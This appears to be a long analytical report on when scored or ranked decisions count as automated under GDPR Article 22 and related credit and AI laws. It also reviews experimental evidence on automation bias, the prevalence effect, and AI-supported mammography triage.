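With a ranking, unlike a fixed credit threshold, whether a decision is solely automated can also depend on how many other people apply. Suppose an applicant scores better than 70% of the others, and the recruiter has time to read 60 applications. In a quiet week with 80 applicants, 24 people rank above her and the recruiter reads her application. In a busy week with 300, 90 people rank above her and the recruiter doesn't reach it. Her application and the software are the same in both weeks, but only the busy week produces a solely automated decision about her. An organisation that wants to know which decisions fall under Article 22 therefore has to know how far down each ranking its staff read.

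Article 22 protects only the person a decision concerns, so it would do much less to help the future victim of an attack that a low-ranked tip had warned about. A separate directive also covers police work in the EU, and the CJEU has dealt with air passenger screening under different rules.

### One hiring process, two kinds of decision

Most of the employers the ICO worked with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions. Typically, a hiring manager saw a "fit" score for each candidate on a dashboard and chose who went through to the next stage, which the employers took as proof that a person was deciding. But the ICO concluded that these employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

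The regulator often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-ranked candidates. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too much on the scores when there were many applications.

In the ICO's example, a manager studies green candidates and only glances at red ones. The red rejections are solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The decisions about green candidates are human because the manager weighs up their scores, profiles and answers. Decisions about amber candidates can be either, since the manager opens only some of their applications. If there were 40 green candidates, 80 amber and 180 red, and the manager opened 30 of the amber applications and rejected the other 50 unread, the process would contain 70 human decisions and 230 automated ones.

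An employer that describes the whole process as human will have offered none of the 230 applicants legal safeguards. If someone asks how the process works, the employer can truthfully describe a manager spending time on real applications, because a manager did that for the other 70.

The ICO does not object to ranking as such. In another of its examples, a tool ranks candidates on their interview answers, and a recruiter goes through every score and profile, reads the answers, considers other material such as CVs and then decides. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement throughout. It also wants developers to reconsider how they design and market these tools. It had found earlier that many developers did not intend their scores to determine any outcome.

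These findings are a regulator's account of its dealings with employers, so they don't show how common the problem is across the economy. The ICO cites a survey from Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. That figure is self-reported, and the people it counts knew they were automating, so they are not the group the ICO worries about most.

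### What an explanation must contain

After SCHUFA, a company whose score counts as a decision owes people an explanation, but the judgment did not settle how much the company must tell them. The next major ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her credit standing as too poor.

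Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claimed trade secret protection, and lost in October 2019. The court found that the company had not told CK enough to understand her score. The company had said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling.

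CK sued again, and this time the court appointed an expert. The expert said CK should receive the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also said the company should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on a profile in which she was rated as unable to pay €10 a month.

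The CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation, though in a different form from the expert's. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much CK may see. The CJEU held that Austrian law could not exclude access as a rule in such cases, as it had done.

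This makes the right fairly strong in law, but CK waited more than five years between the first court's decision and the CJEU's. Others may now get answers sooner. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

An explanation of the score would be incomplete for someone whose application went unread. A job applicant might learn that one more year of experience would have raised her score by five points. She also needs to know that the recruiter stopped reading at a certain score, and that nobody opened her application. The words "actually applied" arguably cover the cut-off too. But the GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for automated decisions. An employer that sincerely believes its manager decided won't think it has to give her one, and she can't easily find out that it is wrong.

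### What a refused borrower can demand

Since 20 November 2026, many EU borrowers have been able to seek human review largely without having to establish that a credit score was itself the decision. The EU adopted a new Consumer Credit Directive in 2023 and required member states to apply it from that date. If a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that turns someone down must tell them about the automated processing and their right to a human assessment.

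Because the directive covers any credit assessment that "involves" automated processing, the borrower can get a review regardless of how closely the underwriter studied the file, if at all. Under Article 22, a lender can argue that the safeguards don't apply because its underwriter took a real part in the decision.

The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It takes effect through national laws, so a borrower in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce it directly against a private bank. The review it provides comes after the refusal, from someone who may already know the machine's result.

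In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in February 2026. Under Article 22A, an organisation judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far profiling produced the result. Under Article 22C, the organisation must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers to specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. A UK borrower can therefore get much the same human review as an EU borrower, but only if no person was meaningfully involved in the original decision. The lender will usually hold all the evidence of that involvement. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU delivered it after Brexit.

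US federal law entitles rejected borrowers to reasons, but not generally to have a person reconsider the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender that rejects a consumer's application must normally notify them within 30 days of receiving the completed application. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These duties apply whether a person or a machine decided, so the borrower doesn't have to prove that the decision was automated.

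Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone on the basis of a credit report must tell them that the agency did not make the decision and can't explain it. SCHUFA took almost exactly this position and lost. But US law also requires the lender to give reasons, whatever the source of the score, and the agency to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them, for a reasonable fee, whatever anyone later uses them for. Verfassungsblog suggests that EU regulators might draw on this approach. Borrowers can also dispute errors in their credit reports, but that doesn't help if the data is right and the score treats them unfairly.

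Recent US changes have mostly concerned other matters. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amendments to the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act that deal with discrimination claims and special lending programmes and would not change the duty to give reasons. California has adopted rules on automated decisions with duties that start on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy rules, so the effect on ordinary bank loans may be small.

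| | When the right applies | Explanation | Review by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions; otherwise as the authorising law provides |
| EU, Consumer Credit Directive | Any automated processing of personal data in the credit assessment, from 20 November 2026 | A clear explanation of the assessment | Yes, of the assessment and the decision |
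| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, since 5 February 2026 | Information about the decision | Yes |
| US federal credit law | Refusals of credit, whoever or whatever decided | Specific principal reasons; the score and its key factors where the lender used one | No general right, though borrowers can dispute errors in the data |

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

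The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for the companies that build and use credit-scoring systems. It classes as high-risk both systems that filter job applications and systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. A system that performs only a preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, so a lender could not claim the exemption by describing its ranking as preparation for an underwriter.

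Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system should be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another article requires the lender to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

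None of this requires a person to check each refusal. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers set no similar rule for credit. A lender could probably comply by having a trained overseer monitor the whole system and step in when something looks wrong. That is closer to the view that people should sample and test a system than to the view that they should assess every case.

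The duties haven't started yet. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes that they were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. The reasons given in its preamble are delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. A scoring system already in use on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that makes no significant design changes to its existing scorecard could therefore stay outside Article 14 indefinitely.

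### How wide the category should be

A serious objection to the SCHUFA approach is that it treats too many things as decisions. Lenders, insurers, landlords and employers all use scores, and most of those scores influence somebody. If influence is enough to make a score a decision, a company that calculates one may be making decisions about people it has never dealt with, in transactions it knows nothing about.

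Verfassungsblog, which welcomes the judgment, points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion but not when another considers it alongside other evidence. The credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each bank will use the score. One solution is to treat every score from a credit agency as a decision, which would be simpler to apply but would include scores that lenders barely use.

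It is also unclear what human intervention at an agency would achieve. An employee at SCHUFA could correct a mistaken entry and recalculate the score, but could not grant the loan and might not know about the borrower's new job or the reason for an old debt. Only the lender can weigh those facts and change the outcome. A rule that treats the agency's score as the decision helps people get an explanation, but it could weaken their claim to a proper hearing at the bank if the bank considers the decision already made.

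*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that EU governments are giving more power to regulators whose "maximalist readings" of data law made reform necessary. The European Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would let organisations rely on the exceptions in Article 22 even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

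The change may not survive, because an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, appears to have dropped it (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament had not yet adopted its position, and talks cannot begin until it does (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment therefore still apply.

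The complaint that this definition of a decision is too broad is partly overstated. The effect on the person still has to be significant, which excludes most online advertising, for example. The judgment also concerned a score that nearly always led to refusal, so a lender that gives a score modest weight can argue that its case is different. A score that counts as a decision is still lawful if an exception applies. The complaint is weak where a low score means that nobody opens the file, because a score is only advice if somebody receives and considers it.

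The hard cases are those in which someone opens the file. Two banks might each receive 1,000 applications with low scores and refuse 980 of them. At one, underwriters read every file properly and find that the scores are usually right. At the other, they click "refuse" and make an occasional exception for a customer they know. A court that looked only at outcomes, as the CJEU largely did, would find that both banks draw strongly on the score. The ICO would distinguish between them, because its approach depends on what the underwriters did. But the refusal rates are identical, so telling the banks apart would require checking what the underwriters do with applications that the machine has scored wrongly.

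## Whether reviewers catch errors in the cases they are shown

A bank can rarely check how its underwriters handle wrongly scored applications, because it doesn't know which scores are wrong. Researchers can test reviewers by planting wrong advice among good advice and counting how often people follow it.

Automation bias can lead participants to make two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on bad advice, such as rejecting a sound applicant because of a low score, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the software didn't flag. A fair test also includes good advice, because without it, a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would look like one who could tell good advice from bad.

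### Doctors and wrong advice

Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can use cases with known answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with the AI, they changed their answer to agree with it 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, which is about 7% of all the assessments. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI was wrong, because only in those cases could agreeing with it mean giving up a correct answer.

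Doctors also follow wrong advice from language models, even after training in how to question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, conventional references or both. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors who got suggestions without these errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the other group.

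These averages probably understate the harm, since they include three cases in which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases where they appeared. About 30% of the doctors didn't consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that suggests it is. Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the level people reached without help.

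Reviewers also do badly at checking text written by a machine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed omissions about as often as false statements. An analyst who reads a machine's summary of a tip has a similar job, which is harder without the original call or message.

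An older experiment found much larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
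|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were good, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that checked only routine results would have had little reason to prefer the experienced readers. The figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic, because the study didn't use a real AI and the researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. But they do show that even when radiologists have years of practice and can see the image themselves, a wrong suggestion can lead them to misread it.

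*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with an AI usually did better than people alone but worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone outperformed people. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task can more easily tell when the AI is wrong.

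### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

Doctors in these experiments mostly erred by trusting the machine too much. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruiters and bankers ignored the machine much more often but still failed to correct it. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. Each person spent five minutes adding up short sums and then decided how much of a loan to repay, which gave the researchers a real record of each person's work and repayment.

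The researchers trained two kinds of AI on these records. The "fair" one graded people on age, education, income and an interview score. The other also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. 1,411 professionals in HR and banking then each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. They could earn more by choosing people who performed well. About a third worked without an AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the discriminatory one. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned the group with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

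The warning made no difference. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them equally fair. They didn't follow either closely. Even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Staff overrode 45% of the machine's strongest recommendations, but their judgement added nothing. Bankers with no AI got back an average of 109 points for every 100 they lent, no better than choosing at random. Bankers with the discriminatory AI got back 110, and they would have got 120 by always following it. Recruiters showed the same pattern. These figures may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test. Even so, an override rate is clearly a poor guide to whether the overrides are correct.

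The effect on discrimination depended on who was choosing. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women. The discriminatory AI led the men among them to favour men instead, and it made the professionals as a whole less likely to choose Italians. With the fair AI, the men showed no gender bias. German professionals using it remained biased against Italians, even though it ignored nationality. The reviewers therefore failed to correct some of the discriminatory AI's bias, and they added their own bias when using the fair AI.

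Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it, so an employer couldn't find out how staff use a tool by asking them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they generally put their employer's perspective first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The researchers deliberately limited the AI to facts that the professionals could also see. This made the comparison clean, but it made oversight especially hard because the professionals had no phone call, reference or document that might have shown a grade to be wrong.

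### Why people miss rare things

Even without bad advice, reviewers can also miss cases that matter because such cases are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first measured it in people searching for targets in pictures. When they cut the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Radiologists and US airport screeners are also prone to the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

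Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that people in these experiments change how much evidence they demand before they say "yes". The searchers don't become worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Under a leading account of the effect, they also have a second threshold, which determines how long they look before giving up.

A ranking raises the prevalence of important items among those that reviewers see and lowers it among the rest. In the running example, prevalence is 15% above the cut-off and about 0.05% below it, compared with 0.2% overall. Reviewers should therefore miss fewer of the important items they are shown than they would if they read the whole pile, which is a point in favour of ranking.

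The gain from ranking could be large. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to this work and an agency had enough staff to read everything. At a prevalence of 0.2%, reviewers would probably miss at least 30% of the 200 important items and so find at most 140. With the ranking, prevalence among the items shown lies between Wolfe's two conditions, so reviewers would find between 105 and 140 of the 150 important items they see, while reading a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough, because a threat in plain words may be easier to notice than a faint shape in an X-ray, but it suggests that reviewers could miss many important items even if they read everything.

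The 15% is also an average over a sorted list. Suppose the first 200 items contain 100 that matter, the next 300 contain 40, and the last 500 contain 10. As a reviewer works down the list, the share of items that matter falls from one in two to one in 50. By then, both the low scores and a long run of harmless items suggest that there is nothing left to find. The radiologists in Singapore who spent 12 seconds on films graded normal may have been responding to such a cue.

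Feedback seems to affect how strongly this happens. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which people became more reluctant to say "yes" only if they learned after each attempt whether they had been right. This is probably because feedback teaches people how rare the targets are, which they can also learn in other ways. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students got no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but were told before each block how many of the cells would be cancerous. When the figure was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A visible score or rank gives a reviewer much the same information.

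The effect should be worst below the cut-off, where only about one in every 1,980 unshown items matters, and someone checking a sample may well miss it when it comes up. However, none of these experiments used a ranked queue, so any conclusions about reviewers' performance on either side of a cut-off are inferred from simpler tasks.

### The hotline staff who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a machine comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault created conditions that no researcher could ethically have created. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect warrant an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be taken into care or be the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal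 from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often by returning zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that most of the ones staff had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

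Staff used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Before its launch, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards 71%. They investigated 66% of all the cases that carried the label on screen, but 57% of those that carried it because of the fault.

Staff did better still at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They investigated referrals that should have been mandatory at nearly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. Their concern seems to have been justified, because among the referrals scored 11 to 15 that they sent on, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the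 others.

The study doesn't show whether staff would have noticed errors in the model itself. They corrected a data fault, and a "true" score here is only what the model would have produced with correct data. Staff also investigated more than half of the families whom the fault had wrongly labelled, though some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of all referrals.

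De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good result, based partly on talks with county staff, but they couldn't test them separately. The workers had heard the allegation or could read it. They also had direct access to the county's records, which still held the correct information, and had time to look at them. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to assess a family without a score. They had the authority to disagree, and used it even when that meant going to a supervisor.

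The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to reject the AI's advice, but they had no information beyond what the AI used. Dratsch's radiologists had the whole mammogram and were trained to read it without an AI, yet wrong suggestions misled most of them. So reviewers may need independent information to catch an AI's errors, but having it isn't enough.

The ease of checking may explain much of the difference. If the tool counts no earlier reports about a family and the records list six, a worker can see that the score must be too low. A faint shadow on a mammogram doesn't show as clearly whether the AI is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. The hotline tool also showed only a number, while ChatGPT gave the doctors in Pakistan a plausible diagnosis. De-Arteaga and colleagues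 think explanations might have exposed the fault, but might equally have discouraged staff from opening the records.

At the hotline, unlike in a ranked queue, a worker dealt with every referral in the study, however low its score, and staff investigated around 30% of those with the lowest displayed scores. If the county had used the tool to close low-scoring reports automatically, the same capable workers would never have seen the cases whose low scores they overrode.

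### Judging before seeing the score

Having people decide before they see a machine's suggestion reduced over-reliance in research cited by *Trusting the Tool*. Similarly, software marks on mammograms mislead readers more when they are present from the start than when they appear after a first judgement, according to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*.

Deciding before seeing the machine's answer helps reviewers when the machine is wrong, but can make them slightly less accurate when it is right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to use a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group did significantly better,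 by 8.9 points. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as either group, so the doctors gained by relying on it. Deciding first also added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven, although that difference could be chance too.

Having reviewers commit to an estimate before they see the AI's also protects them only partly from its errors. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this, and 38 times they still gave up a correct answer.

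In a ranked queue, a reviewer can't really judge an item before learning its score, because its place in the list gives the score away. The agency would have to hide the rank as well, for instance by shuffling the 1,000 items before handing them out. Reviewers would then have no reason to relax towards the end, and the agency could mix in any low-ranked items it wants checked. But shuffling would delay some urgent items, which could be dangerous if the top item is a threat to someone's life. An agency could deal with the most urgent items in order and shuffle the others. The idea of shuffling follows from the research on timing and prevalence, but nobody seems to have tested it on a real queue.

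### Explanations and warnings

Explanations have a poor record as a safeguard. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the harm. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also saw explanations, with a plus or minus beside each of an applicant's characteristics. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, even though its explanations could show a plus next to "male". The EDPS includes the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight in its list of "flawed assumptions".

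According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can check a quotation of a threatening sentence in seconds if it links to its place in the original message, but a note that the tip scored highly because of "threatening language" gives them little to check. The Home Office's interview summaries couldn't be checked this way because they gave no references to the transcript. Even a good quotation, though, won't reveal a threat that the machine missed.

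Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers had planted serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9.

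The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show which of them caused the result. The warning also works only if the other models don't repeat the first one's error. If they all make the same error, the reviewer sees a green light on a bad recommendation and may trust it more than before. An agency could apply the idea to a queue by showing reviewers where a second, differently built model ranks cases differently.

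### Time, practice and second readers

Laws and guidance often call for enough time to review each case. Time probably matters, but there is little direct evidence of its effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct answer about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. No trial seems to have compared reviewers with and without a daily case limit, so a cap of 50 or 500 cases a day is a management judgement for now.

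Practice cases can counter the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, where people label medical images in contests. Only 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous throughout, but the researchers varied the proportion in a separate set of images on which people got feedback. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. A reviewer who thinks a tip is 30% likely to be serious would probably answer "no", and the agency would not learn of that doubt. The downside is more false alarms, which an agency may accept if a second look takes little effort. An agency can also plant the same kind of case to test reviewers.

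Whether a second reader helps depends on how the agency combines the opinions. Suppose three reviewers each have a probability p of catching an important item and make mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them catch it is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If p is 80%, the majority catches about 90%. If p is below 50%, the majority does worse than one person. Epping and colleagues saw this happen with the students who missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The group missed more of these cells as more opinions, up to seven, were combined by majority vote. An agency that looks for rare items should therefore escalate anything that either of two readers flags, although this too produces more false alarms.

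The second reader must also be independent. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI had instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it anyway. Two people working separately avoid this problem, but they may still miss the same items if both have learned that almost nothing in the queue matters.

Second readers also take time that could go to other cases. In the running example, reviewers who read 1,000 items once and catch 80% of the important ones find 120. They could instead read the top 500 twice. If those contain 140 important items, as supposed above, and the two readers err independently, together they will catch 96% of them, or about 134. But if both readers always miss the same items, they will find only 112, and 500 more items will go unread.

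## What clinical triage shows about letting a machine allocate attention

European guidelines for breast cancer screening recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although nearly all scans are normal and many countries are short of radiologists. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested letting software choose which scans got a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

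### One reader or two

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues randomly assigned half the women to ordinary double reading and half to reading supported by a program called Transpara, which gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see every score. For scans scored 8 or higher, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but readers looked at the marks only after a first reading without them. If a scan was in the riskiest 1%, readers had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

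The figures below also draw on *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
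| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because they include the ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer of them per woman, but the difference was not statistically significant (the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more), so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed.

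The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. The researchers randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so both should have contained about the same number of cancers, but 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists with the AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the gap. Hernström and colleagues reported 68 cancers in the AI group that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 45 in the other group. These are the cancers most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment, but the lowest-grade ones did not increase.

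The saving in work is much clearer, with 44% fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. But it may free less time than that figure suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend about 9% of their working time reading screening scans, so a 44% cut would free about 4% of their time. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* likewise warns that AI-assisted reading won't meet the UK's immediate need for more radiologists.

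### A person still read every scan

Lång and colleagues' interim figures cover 39,996 women in the AI group. One radiologist read each of 36,815 scans, and two read each of the 2,875 with the top score. The software failed to score the remaining 306, which went to ordinary double reading. Lång said in Healio's *Q&A* (2025) that "there was always a radiologist in the loop".

The trial therefore supports using a score to decide how closely people look at a case, but it didn't test hiding cases from them. Every woman had a radiologist who could call her back whatever her score, and most women lost only the second opinion.

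The score also affected how the remaining reader approached the scan. The researchers write that they meant to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers who saw a low score to call back fewer healthy women, and readers who saw a high one to miss fewer cancers. False alarms didn't increase, which Lång and colleagues took as a sign that the scores had not produced harmful automation bias. But a reader who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers without raising more false alarms. The later count of interval cancers is a better test, and its result is somewhat reassuring.

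The result may depend on who read the images. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, most had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and nobody with two years or less could read alone. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most, so a hospital with junior staff might do worse. Lång and colleagues also warn that readers could come to rely too much on the software over time.

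The interim figures show why hospitals might want to go further. Scans scored 1 to 7 made up three-quarters of the AI group and accounted for about two-thirds of all readings, but radiologists found only six cancers among these 30,464 women, or about one per 5,000 scans. If nobody had read those scans, screening would have missed six of the 244 cancers it found, or 2.5%. Because the count is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The six also include only cancers that a single reader noticed while knowing the score was low.

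### Leaving low-scored scans unread

The Spanish trial AITIC tested that next step in Córdoba with the same software. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, radiologists would read only the scans that scored above 7. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports results for 31,301 women. The AI strategy treated low-scored scans as normal without a reading, while two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. It cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which is about seven more women called back for each extra cancer found.

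Every scan in the study also had an ordinary double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. This meant that no woman depended on the software alone, and the researchers could see what the AI strategy would have missed.

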